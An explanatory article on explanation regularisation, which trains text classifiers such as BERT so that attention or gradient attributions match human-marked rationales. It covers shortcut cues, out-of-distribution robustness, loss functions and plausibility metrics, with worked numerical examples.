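# Explanation regularisation for text classifiers: plausible attributions and out-of-distribution robustness

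## What is explanation regularisation and why might it help?

Explanation regularisation (ER) is a way of training a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Ordinary training uses example texts and their correct labels. ER also uses the words in each text that a person marked as the reason for the label, and penalises the classifier when the words that seem to have driven its output differ from the marked words. Researchers hope that the classifier will use the evidence a person would use, and so make fewer mistakes on texts unlike those in its training set.

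### Shortcuts and shifted data

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained several sentiment classifiers on 3,400 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). One was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that here gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. It correctly labelled 85.1% of unseen film reviews, 81.8% of Yelp reviews, 74.7% of Amazon product reviews and 61.2% of Twitter posts.

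Inspecting the weights of such a model suggests part of the reason. "Romantic" ranked among the strongest signs of a positive review and "horror" among the strongest signs of a negative one. Genre correlates with sentiment in that collection of reviews, but a romantic film can be terrible, and genre is no help in classifying a review of a kitchen appliance. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg". Many of the director's films have good reviews, so the name becomes a sign of praise, and a classifier that uses it may misclassify reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

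Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train on about 80% of it and test on the rest. As *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points out, the shortcut is then equally present in both parts, so using it raises the test score. Data drawn in the same way as the training set are called in-distribution (ID), and data that differ from it in source, topic or style are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A shortcut starts to reduce accuracy only on OOD data.

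A drop on OOD data doesn't prove that a shortcut caused it, since product reviews also contain words that are rare in film reviews. One can at least look for shortcuts in the weights of a support vector machine, but a modern neural network has no comparable list to read. BERT, the strongest model in the same comparison, still dropped from 90.2% on film reviews to 85.3% on Yelp, 80.0% on Amazon and 79.3% on Twitter. Its drop was clearly smaller than the support vector machine's only on Twitter.

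### Tokens, attention and attributions

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known encoder model, and recent work on ER mostly uses it or one of its relatives. It is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training computes a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Google first trained BERT to fill in missing words in a large body of text. Anyone can then turn it into a sentiment classifier by training it further on a few thousand labelled reviews, which is called fine-tuning.

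The network works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and revises these lists in a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention computes, for each token, a set of weights over all the tokens in the text, and uses these weights to combine information from them. To classify the text, a small final layer takes the list of numbers for an extra token at the start of the text and turns it into a probability for each label.

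By the last layer, then, information from every word has been mixed many times, and the network contains no direct record of how much "horror" influenced the prediction. An attribution gives each input token a score to estimate that influence. One technique uses the classification token's attention weights in the last layer as the scores. Another calculates how much the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. Different techniques can give different scores for the same text and classifier, and much of the later argument about ER depends on this.

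The human counterpart is the rationale, the tokens that a person marks as the reason for a label. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, give the example of the review "I hate this movie", which is labelled negative and in which the annotator marks "hate". The rationale is stored as a 0 or 1 for each token, here 0, 1, 0, 0.

### The training objective

In its simplest form ER adds one term to the ordinary loss. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write it as

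$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability. The explanation loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$ is small when the attribution agrees with the human rationale, by some measure of distance such as the average absolute difference per token. The number $\lambda$, zero or larger, sets the exchange rate between them. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, the optimiser will accept more classification error in return for a closer match to the rationale.

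Each training step runs a review through the network and computes the label probabilities and the attribution. It then compares the probabilities with the label and the attribution with the rationale, and changes the parameters to reduce the weighted sum. The attribution technique used in the loss is called guided, because training acts on it directly. Any other technique, applied afterwards as a check, is called non-guided.

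ER uses rationales only during training. The finished classifier takes plain text as input, and its architecture is unchanged. This distinguishes ER from systems in which one module picks out the important words and another classifies from those words alone. Not every training text needs a rationale, because the extra loss term can be left out for texts without one. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), for example, the penalty applies only to posts that are labelled offensive or hateful and have a rationale.

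"Regularisation" means steering training towards some solutions over others that fit the data about as well. Usually many such solutions exist. Among the classifiers that label film reviews accurately, some rely on words like "wonderful" and "dull", some on directors and genres, and probably most on a mixture. The rationale provides a basis for choosing among them that the labels alone don't. The hope, as *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) puts it, is that the classifier will solve the task "in a manner that follows humans' reasoning process".

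### Where the idea came from

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, introduced rationales of this kind to reduce the number of labelled examples needed. They described the problem as credit assignment. Any of the hundreds of words in a review might account for its label, and a learning algorithm needs many reviews to learn which ones do, while a person who has just read the review already knows. So they asked annotators to highlight the phrases that would tell someone to see the film or avoid it, giving "The romance was enchanting" as one example. One of the three researchers marked up 1,800 reviews this way, with between eight and nine phrases in a typical review.

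Their classifier was a support vector machine, and they used no attributions. From each review $x$ they made contrast examples $v$ by deleting a highlighted phrase. For a positive review they then required

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

where $w$ is the list of word weights, $w \cdot x$ is the classifier's score for the review and $\mu$ is a margin. In plain terms, the classifier must become less sure of "positive" once the phrase is gone. (Training could violate the constraint at a cost.) This bears directly on what the classifier does when the evidence disappears, which later methods mostly gave up.

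It wasn't obvious how to apply rationales to deep networks, where a word has no weight of its own. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed using the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. An annotator marks inputs that should not matter, and the loss penalises large gradients there. They tested this on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch identified the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but 55% of the test images. The annotation for this dataset marks the patch as irrelevant.

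Ross and colleagues marked irrelevant inputs because the right gradient for an irrelevant input is zero. It is hard to say how large the gradient should be for a relevant input, since it can properly be small when the classifier is already confident. They also stated the assumption behind the method, writing that constraining explanations should change behaviour "if explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior".

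Two papers applied the approach to neural networks for text in 2019. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, started from a classifier of toxic comments that gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085. They added a penalty that pulled the attributions of listed identity words towards zero. In a separate experiment with little training data, they pulled the attributions of known toxic words towards one. Their human input was a word list that applied to every comment, which takes much less work than marking each text.

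In *Saliency Learning*, Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019) marked the relevant words in individual texts, whereas Ross and colleagues had marked irrelevant features. They argued that it is often unrealistic to call any word in a sentence completely irrelevant, even a very common one, while people can fairly easily point to the words that support a label. Their loss penalised the network when a marked word counted against the correct label. They had no human annotators, so they built approximate rationales from existing annotations, such as the words that signal an event in a news sentence. Both papers used convolutional networks, a type that predates BERT. Later work uses the same two-part loss with BERT and its successors. For example, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) applies it to the attention weights of BERT and the newer ModernBERT.

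### Plausibility, faithfulness and reliance

The "if" in Ross and colleagues' argument depends on the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In ER, an attribution is plausible if it agrees with the human rationale. Reliance is how much the classifier's prediction actually depends on given tokens, whatever any attribution shows.

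A classifier might label the review "Spielberg has made a wonderful film" positive because of the name. Replacing "Spielberg" with an unknown director flips the prediction to negative, while replacing "wonderful" with a neutral word has no effect. If an attribution technique gives its highest score to "wonderful", the attribution is plausible, because a person would have marked the same word, but unfaithful, because the classifier relies on "Spielberg". Another technique that scores "Spielberg" highest gives a faithful but implausible attribution. Switching between the two techniques changes the attribution but not the classifier. ER is supposed to change the classifier, so that replacing "wonderful" would change the prediction and replacing the name would not.

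Jacovi and Goldberg warn in particular about explanations that a system has learned to produce from human examples. They discuss a separate component that is trained on human-written justifications and then writes one for each prediction. Its output will sound right, but nothing ties it to how the prediction was made. ER is in a better position because the attribution comes from the classifier's own computations. However, ER also trains explanations to look human, so their resemblance to human explanations is weak evidence of anything else, including how the classifier made its prediction.

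Human rationales record what a person would use to classify a text, so they can't show whether an attribution is faithful to what the classifier used. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, therefore scores agreement with people separately from faithfulness. Researchers can't observe a network's reasoning directly, so they measure faithfulness by proxies, such as how much the prediction changes when they delete the highest-scoring tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

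A pattern can also correlate with a label in the data without the classifier relying on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for shortcuts in a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a particular label by about ten. They then edited the pattern out of the texts while preserving the meaning. By that test, neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a close relative, depended on it. The same test found no exploited words in BERT sentiment classifiers for film reviews, but the candidates were words that express sentiment, so this is little evidence about names and genres. A suspicious word in the training data is therefore only a reason to test whether the classifier relies on it.

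### The assumed chain

The case for ER depends on three claims: training makes the guided attribution plausible, a classifier whose attribution is plausible actually relies on the marked tokens, and a classifier that relies on those tokens is more robust on OOD data. Ferreira and colleagues point out that earlier work often assumed the second claim, having checked only the attribution that the loss had trained. Each claim can fail while the others hold, and each can be tested separately.

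The easiest claim to test is that the guided attribution becomes plausible. Researchers can have people mark the rationales in reviews held out from training, then compare those marks with the attribution. The claim could fail if the two losses conflict and the optimiser reaches a good classification score but a poor match to the rationale.

It is less certain that a model with plausible attributions actually relies on the words they highlight. Suppose the guided attribution is the attention in the last layer. Earlier layers may already have mixed information about "Spielberg" into the vector at the position of "wonderful". The last layer can then put nearly all its weight on "wonderful", satisfying the explanation loss, and still pass on information about the director's name. To detect this, researchers can apply attribution techniques that were not guided in training, especially those that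 track information through the whole network, or change the words and see whether the prediction changes.

Relying on rationale tokens seems likely to make a classifier more robust, because a word like "dull" is a complaint about a film, a restaurant or a novel, while "Spielberg" is informative only about films. However, a marked word can change its meaning with the subject. "Unpredictable" is praise for a thriller but a complaint about a washing machine. Rationales are also incomplete. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they did not need to mark everything, so some unmarked words are good evidence, and a classifier that ignores them may do worse. The direct test is to compare classifiers that rely on the marked tokens to different degrees and see whether those that rely on them more are more accurate on OOD data.

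Better OOD accuracy alone would not confirm the chain, because an extra penalty may help a network for reasons unrelated to the words it relies on, for example by making a small training set harder to memorise. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore also train classifiers with the same penalty but replace the human rationale with randomly chosen tokens.

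## How is a classifier trained to match human rationales?

ER repeats the same training step thousands of times. We can illustrate one step with the sentence "the plot is thin but wonderfully acted", which has the label positive and the rationale "wonderfully acted". For simplicity, the example treats each word as one token and ignores the special tokens that BERT adds to every text.

### One training step

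Suppose the network gives "positive" a probability of 0.7. The classification loss is the negative natural logarithm of the correct label's probability, here $-\ln 0.7 = 0.357$.

The attribution comes next. Suppose that the guided technique is the attention of the classification token in the last layer, with these weights:

| | the | plot | is | thin | but | wonderfully | acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
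| Attention | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Thin" has the largest weight, more than the two marked words together. The attention weights add up to 1 and the rationale adds up to 2, so they aren't directly comparable. Dividing the rationale by the number of marked words gives a target that also adds up to 1. The average absolute difference between attention and target is then

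$$\frac{0.05+0.15+0.05+0.35+0.08+0.30+0.38}{7} = 0.194$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the total loss is $0.357 + 0.194 = 0.551$. Training computes the gradient of this total with respect to the parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

If changing a parameter would raise the probability of "positive" but also draw more attention to "thin", the terms partly cancel and the parameter moves less. In practice, each step averages the losses over a batch of texts, and Ferreira and colleagues used batches of 32 in their experiments.

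When attention is the guided technique, the explanation loss has no direct effect on the small classification layer that predicts the label, because attention weights in the last attention layer depend only on the layers before it.

### Why the attribution must be differentiable and cheap

A guided attribution must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the parameters produces a correspondingly small change in the scores. Suppose the attribution were instead a list of the two highest-scoring words, here "thin" and "wonderfully". Raising the weight of "acted" from 0.12 to 0.13 would be progress, but it would change neither the list nor the loss. The gradient would be zero, so the loss would give the optimiser no direction to move in.

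It must also require little computation, because training computes it for every text at every step. Perturbation methods, which alter the input and record how the prediction changes, tend to require too much. The simplest version deletes one token at a time and reruns the network, which takes seven extra runs for the example sentence and 489 for an average review in the IMDb data that Herrewijnen and colleagues use. LIME and SHAP, popular methods that estimate each token's effect from many altered copies of the text, can need several hundred thousand runs with large models, according to *AtMan* (2023). Researchers have occasionally guided a model with a perturbation method, but most work on ER uses attention or gradients.

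### Attention in the last layer

A layer of BERT contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. In each head $h$, the network turns the vector of the classification token into a query $q_h$ and the vector of each token $t$ into a key $k_{h,t}$. The better the key matches the query, the larger the weight. Averaged over $H$ heads, the attribution of token $t$ is

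$$a_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\exp(q_h \cdot k_{h,t}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q_h \cdot k_{h,j}/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ the length of the key vectors. The network computes these weights anyway to make its prediction, so the attribution costs almost nothing.

An attention weight on "acted" may still pass on information about "thin" that earlier layers mixed into its representation. The weights also have no sign, so a weight of 0.35 on "thin" could mean that the word counts for "positive", counts against it, or hardly matters.

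### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input words. Let $A^{(l)}$ be the table of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, with one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position that supplies it. Every layer also adds its input to its output, so each position keeps some of its earlier content. Rollout represents this by mixing the attention table half and half with the identity matrix $I$, in which each position takes everything from itself:

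$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R^{(l)} = \hat{A}^{(l)} R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

The attribution is the classification token's row of $R^{(L)}$, where $L$ is the last layer. Multiplying the matrices adds up all the paths by which information could travel from an input word to that token. For example, suppose the position of "wonderfully" gives 60% of its attention to "thin" in the second-to-last layer. Rollout then passes $0.5 \times 0.6 = 30\%$ of the weight at that position down to "thin", while last-layer attention would assign all of it to "wonderfully".

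This makes rollout a global technique, so an explanation loss on rollout acts directly on the attention in every layer. Ferreira and colleagues find that the gradient of rollout at layer $l$ has a term containing the gradient of rollout at layer $l-1$, and so on recursively down to the first layer. The gradient of last-layer attention has no such term, so a loss on last-layer attention can still change the lower layers through the vectors they pass upwards, but it does not penalise where those layers direct their attention.

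Rollout is an approximation because it assumes an even split between attention and retained content and leaves out everything else a layer does to the vectors. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the network's internal vectors change. Rollout scores also have no sign and, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, are the same whichever label the model predicts.

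How well attention tracks a word's influence seems to depend on the task. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer network to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for last-layer attention and 0.71 for attention rollout. For a sentiment classifier, they compared the scores with input gradients instead and found correlations of only 0.09 and 0.13, respectively. Gradients are also an imperfect measure of influence, but these low correlations are a reason for caution about explanation regularisation, which researchers mostly test on sentiment.

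### Input times gradient

The third common technique starts from the output. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers $e_t$, its embedding. Let $f_y$ be the network's score for label $y$. The attribution multiplies each number in the embedding by the rate at which $f_y$ changes with it, and adds up the products:

$$s_t = e_t \cdot \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial e_t}$$

$s_t$ is a local estimate of the token's contribution to the score, and would be exact if the network were a weighted sum of its inputs. The gradient passes through every layer, including the classification layer, so this is also a global technique. $s_t$ has a sign and is specific to a label, so "thin" can get a negative score for "positive". Joshi and colleagues compute it for the correct label, even when the classifier predicts another, because the annotator marked the words that support the correct label.

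Training on this attribution requires second derivatives. The score $s_t$ already contains a derivative of the output with respect to the input. To reduce the explanation loss, the optimiser needs to know how $s_t$ changes with the parameters $\theta$, and this involves

$$\frac{\partial^2 f_y}{\partial \theta\,\partial e_t}$$

Matching gradient attributions to human rationales requires differentiating the gradient itself. In a toy network with one input $x$ and two weights, $f = vwx$, the gradient with respect to the input is $vw$, and adjusting $w$ requires the rate at which $vw$ changes with $w$, which is $v$. In a large network, the software first runs backwards from the output to the input to compute the attribution, recording the computation as it goes, and then runs backwards through that record. Each training step therefore takes more time and memory than with attention, though far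 less than with most perturbation methods.

Integrated gradients, a related technique, averages the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank text and the real one. The default is 50 inputs, but *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) cut this to three because 50 required too much computation during training.

Joshi and colleagues use the sigmoid function to map raw scores of this kind to values between 0 and 1. The raw scores are so small that nearly all of them would end up close to 0.5, so the researchers first multiply them by 100. With mean absolute error as the loss, the explanation loss still fell by only 1.29% during training, compared with 0.04% without the factor.

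Oddly, this design also penalises unmarked tokens that have no influence, because the sigmoid turns their raw score of 0 into 0.5, while their target is 0. If the scores keep their sign, training can only move "the" towards that target by making the word count against "positive". Ross and colleagues didn't have this problem because they wanted irrelevant inputs to have a gradient of zero.

### Extractors that learn to mark words

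A second trained component can produce the scores instead of a fixed formula. *UNIREX* adds an extractor that outputs one score per token, and trains it to predict the human rationale. The extractor is either a separate network or a small layer on top of the classifier's encoder, the stack of layers that turns tokens into vectors.

Nothing so far ties the extractor's output to how the classifier makes its prediction, so Chan and colleagues add two losses that act on the classifier. They take the highest-scoring words, such as "wonderfully acted". The sufficiency loss is small if the classifier still predicts "positive" from these words alone. The comprehensiveness loss is small if the classifier assigns a lower probability to "positive" when it gets only the remaining words, "the plot is thin but". Zaidan and colleagues placed a similar requirement on their support vector machine in 2007.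 Without these two losses, a version with a separate extractor and only the plausibility loss had the highest plausibility but the lowest faithfulness of all the versions trained on human rationales.

Picking the highest-scoring words has no useful gradient, so in *UNIREX* the sufficiency and comprehensiveness losses train the classifier but cannot correct the extractor's choices, except indirectly when the two share an encoder. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) estimates a gradient instead. It selects words once with the current scores and once with scores shifted according to the loss, using the same random noise both times, and takes the difference between the two selections as the gradient. All the explanation losses can then train the extractor.

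Joshi and colleagues count *UNIREX* as a form of ER, while Ferreira and colleagues use the term only for methods that compute the attribution from the classifier itself. The narrower definition makes more sense here because the argument for ER is that changing the attribution changes the classifier.

### Comparing the attribution with the rationale

Let $a_t$ be the attribution of token $t$ and $r_t$ its target. The two simplest losses are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error:

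$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t |a_t - r_t| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t (a_t - r_t)^2$$

For the example sentence these are 0.194 and 0.056. With attention weights, the absolute error equals $2(1-m)/n$ as long as no marked word exceeds its target, where $m$ is the total attention on the rationale, here 0.32. The error then does not depend on how the weight is divided among the marked words or among the others. The squared error penalises large individual deviations more heavily, so 0.35 on "thin" adds more to it than the same amount spread over five words.

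The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_t r_t \ln\frac{r_t}{a_t} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.20} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.12} = 1.17 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of information for the natural logarithm. Some papers, including Joshi and colleagues', also divide the sum by $n$. Unmarked words have $r_t = 0$ and drop out of the sum, but they still affect it indirectly because any attention they get leaves less for the marked words. KL grows without limit as the weight of any marked word approaches zero, so minimising it encourages the model to cover the whole rationale.

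KL also has a convenient gradient. In a single attention head, its derivative with respect to a token's score before normalisation is $a_t - r_t$, which is 0.35 for "thin", −0.30 for "wonderfully" and −0.38 for "acted". If training could change these scores directly by the negative of the gradient, one step would lower the attention weight of "thin" from 0.35 to 0.25 and raise the weights of the marked words, "wonderfully" and "acted", to 0.27 and 0.18.

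Binary cross-entropy treats each token as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Joshi and colleagues write it as $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t \ln a_t$, which is 0.53 for the example if the targets are the original ones and zeros. For a fixed target, this formula differs from KL only by constants, so the same attention weights minimise both. The formula works for attention because raising one weight lowers the others. With sigmoid scores, it would be zero if every token scored 1, so the usual definition adds a second term, $(1-r_t)\ln(1-a_t)$, that penalises high scores on unmarked tokens.

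The Huber loss is meant to combine squared and absolute error. It equals half the squared error when deviations are small and grows linearly with the absolute error when they exceed a threshold $\delta$. Joshi and colleagues set $\delta = 1$. Since attributions and targets both lie between 0 and 1, the deviation never exceeds this threshold, and the Huber loss is always half the squared error, or 0.028 in the example. Using it is therefore equivalent to using the squared error with half the $\lambda$.

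Order loss drops the idea of a target value. It only requires every marked word to score at least as high as the highest unmarked word, here "thin":

$$\text{Order} = \sum_{t:\,r_t>0}\left(\min\left(\frac{a_t}{\max_{j:\,r_j=0}a_j} - 1,\ 0\right)\right)^2 = \left(\frac{0.20}{0.35}-1\right)^2 + \left(\frac{0.12}{0.35}-1\right)^2 = 0.616$$

Joshi and colleagues recommend it for rationales with some mistakes, because it doesn't force the scores of wrongly marked words as high as possible.

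The losses can rank two attributions differently. The table below compares the original attention with two invented patterns. In the first, attention is nearly even, with 0.15 on each marked word and 0.14 on each of the others. In the second, the unmarked words keep their original weights, but "wonderfully" gets 0.31 and "acted" gets 0.01.

| Loss | Original | Nearly even | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
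| Mean absolute error | 0.194 | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| Mean squared error | 0.056 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 2.20 |
| Order loss | 0.616 | 0 | 0.957 |

The nearly even pattern scores perfectly on order loss, although 70% of its attention lies outside the rationale. It has the worst mean absolute error of the three patterns. Very different attributions can therefore have a low explanation loss. Whether the classifier relies on the marked words is a separate question.

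### Layers and heads

Researchers who guide attention must also choose which layers and heads to include. Joshi and colleagues use the last layer, as do Ferreira and colleagues, who average its heads. In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) compared several options on sentence pairs like those Ravuru and Srivastava searched for shortcuts. Guiding the last layer worked better than guiding earlier ones. They then guided each of the last layer's twelve heads separately, ranked the heads by the resulting accuracy, and found that guiding the best three worked better than guiding all twelve. They argue that heads have different functions and that pushing all of them towards the same words can interfere with those functions.

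They also compute the loss for each head separately and then average the losses, which is stricter than averaging the attention first. Suppose one head puts all its weight on "wonderfully" and another puts all of it on "acted". Their average matches the target perfectly, but neither head does on its own. Averaging the attention therefore lets different heads cover different parts of the rationale, though one head still can't cancel out another's attention to "thin", because the weights can't be negative.

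### Turning the rationale into a target

The worked example divides the rationale by the number of marked words, as Stacey and colleagues do for attention. Ferreira and colleagues do the same for attention and rollout, but leave the rationale as ones and zeros for input times gradient.

Herrewijnen and colleagues instead apply the softmax function, which replaces each value $r_t$ with $e^{r_t}$ and divides by the total. For the example sentence, this gives a target of 0.26 for each marked word and 0.096 for each of the others, and the mean absolute error falls from 0.194 to 0.088 without any change in the classifier. The ranking of the words stays the same, but the target is much weaker, particularly for long texts. An average review in their IMDb data has 489 tokens, of which 33 belong to the rationale. The softmax target gives those 33 tokens about 16% of the attention and the unmarked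 tokens 84%, whereas dividing by the number of marked tokens would give the marked tokens all of the attention. This difference makes results from the two designs hard to compare, even when both papers describe their method as matching attention to human rationales.

### Setting the weight

Stacey and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1.8 and chose 1.0 for BERT and 0.8 for DeBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Ferreira and colleagues tried 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 and kept the value with the lowest classification loss, a criterion that favours classification when the two losses conflict. Joshi and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 300 and chose 1, which reduced the explanation loss most.

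The effect of a given $\lambda$ depends on the length of the text, because the explanation loss has a lower maximum for longer texts. Attention and target each add up to 1, so the absolute differences between them add up to at most 2. The mean absolute error divides this sum by the number of tokens, so it can't exceed 0.286 for the seven-word sentence or 0.004 for a review of 489 tokens. An untrained two-label classifier has a classification loss of about 0.69. With $\lambda = 1$, the explanation loss would then make up less than 1% of the total for the long review, and its gradient also shrinks as the text gets longer.

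The choice of loss and attribution matters as much. Herrewijnen and colleagues measured the starting losses of an untrained BERT classifier on the IMDb reviews and got 0.084 for KL and 0.0000008 for mean squared error, which is about 100,000 times smaller. The loss for input times gradient with ones and zeros as targets doesn't shrink with text length in this way. Ferreira and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and texts of about 25 tokens in all their experiments, and the explanation loss after training was 0.040 for attention and 0.432 for input times gradient.

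To put the two losses on the same scale, Herrewijnen and colleagues divide the classification loss by the explanation loss before training starts, and multiply the explanation loss by the result, $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

A $\lambda$ of 1 then means that both losses start out equally large. In a search between 0.1 and 100, the best values still varied widely with the dataset, the loss and the number of training texts. Constrained training replaces the weight with a limit on the explanation loss.

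### Rationales for single texts and for whole tasks

The rationales described so far are instance-level, meaning that each applies to a single text. They reflect a word's role in its sentence, but someone has to produce them for every text. Joshi and colleagues paid online workers to highlight the words that support a given sentiment label, which took an average of 110 seconds per text.

Some human rationales are derived from other annotations rather than highlighted directly. Much of the work on ER trains classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of short excerpts from film reviews. SST has sentiment labels for every phrase, from single words upwards, and researchers use a heuristic algorithm to turn these labels into marked words. Stacey and colleagues used both highlights and written explanations. For the sentences "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and "A dog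 is sleeping in his bed", an annotator explained that a dog cannot be sleeping while it swims. The researchers marked the words that also appeared in the explanation ("dog", "swims" and "sleeping"), leaving out very common words. Combining highlights and explanations worked slightly better than using either alone.

A task-level rationale is a word list that applies to every text, like the identity terms that Liu and Avci used for toxic comments. For sentiment, Joshi and colleagues merged two dictionaries of emotional words, AFINN and SenticNet, and marked every word in a review that appeared in them. General words of praise and complaint should also be useful for products other than films, but a list marks the same words regardless of the sentence or the label. If it contains both "thin" and "wonderfully", it marks both in the example, and the explanation loss then rewards the model for treating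 "thin" as part of the reason for a positive label.

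## How is the plausibility of an attribution measured?

The explanation loss measures how far an attribution is from the human rationale, but its size also depends on the loss function, the scale of the attribution scores and the length of the text. Researchers therefore measure plausibility with other metrics. Some depend only on how the attribution ranks the tokens. Others count how many of the top-ranked tokens people also marked.

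### Scores based on ranking

The attention weights from the earlier example rank the words in "the plot is thin but wonderfully acted" as follows: "thin" (0.35), "wonderfully" (0.20), "plot" (0.15), "acted" (0.12), "but" (0.08), and "the" and "is" (0.05 each). The marked words, "wonderfully" and "acted", come second and fourth.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The example has 2 × 5 = 10 such pairs. "Wonderfully" outscores every unmarked word except "thin", and "acted" outscores "but", "the" and "is":

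$$\text{AUC} = \frac{4+3}{10} = 0.70$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5 on average. Below 0.5, unmarked tokens tend to rank above marked ones.

Average precision (AP) works down the ranking. Let $P_n$ be the precision at rank $n$, the share of the first $n$ tokens that people marked, and $R_n$ the recall, the share of all marked tokens that are among the first $n$. Then

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n = 0.5\cdot\frac{1}{2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

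Only the ranks where a marked token appears contribute to the sum. Recall at $k$ is $R_k$. The top two words are "thin" and "wonderfully", so recall at 2 is 0.5.

Many papers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Average precision is one way to calculate this area, treating the curve as a series of steps. Joining the points with straight lines can give a different value for the same ranking, so the method of calculation matters for short texts.

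When people marked few tokens, AUC can be high even if the top-scoring tokens are all unmarked, so Ferreira and colleagues also report average precision and recall at $k$. The average IMDb review has 489 tokens, 33 of them marked. If 33 unmarked tokens rank highest and the marked ones come next, each marked token still outscores 423 of the 456 unmarked ones, so the AUC is 0.93. Average precision is 0.31, and recall at 33 is zero.

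The ranking also depends on how negative scores are handled. If "thin" had a score of −0.35 for the label "positive", it would rank last, and the AUC would rise to 0.90. Ferreira and colleagues take absolute values, which would put "thin" first again. This makes sense for finding which words influenced the prediction, but annotators marked only words that support the label.

### Scores based on overlap

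Intersection over union (IOU) compares two sets of tokens by dividing the number in both sets by the number in at least one. The top two words share one word with the rationale, and the two sets together contain three distinct words, so the IOU is 0.33. Token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.5 for the same selection.

Papers use the name "IOU-F1" for at least three calculations. *ERASER* compares unbroken stretches of text, counts a selected stretch as a match if its IOU with a marked one exceeds 0.5, and computes F1 from the matches. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, score a text 1 if the IOU of its whole selection is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, use the name for the plain IOU.

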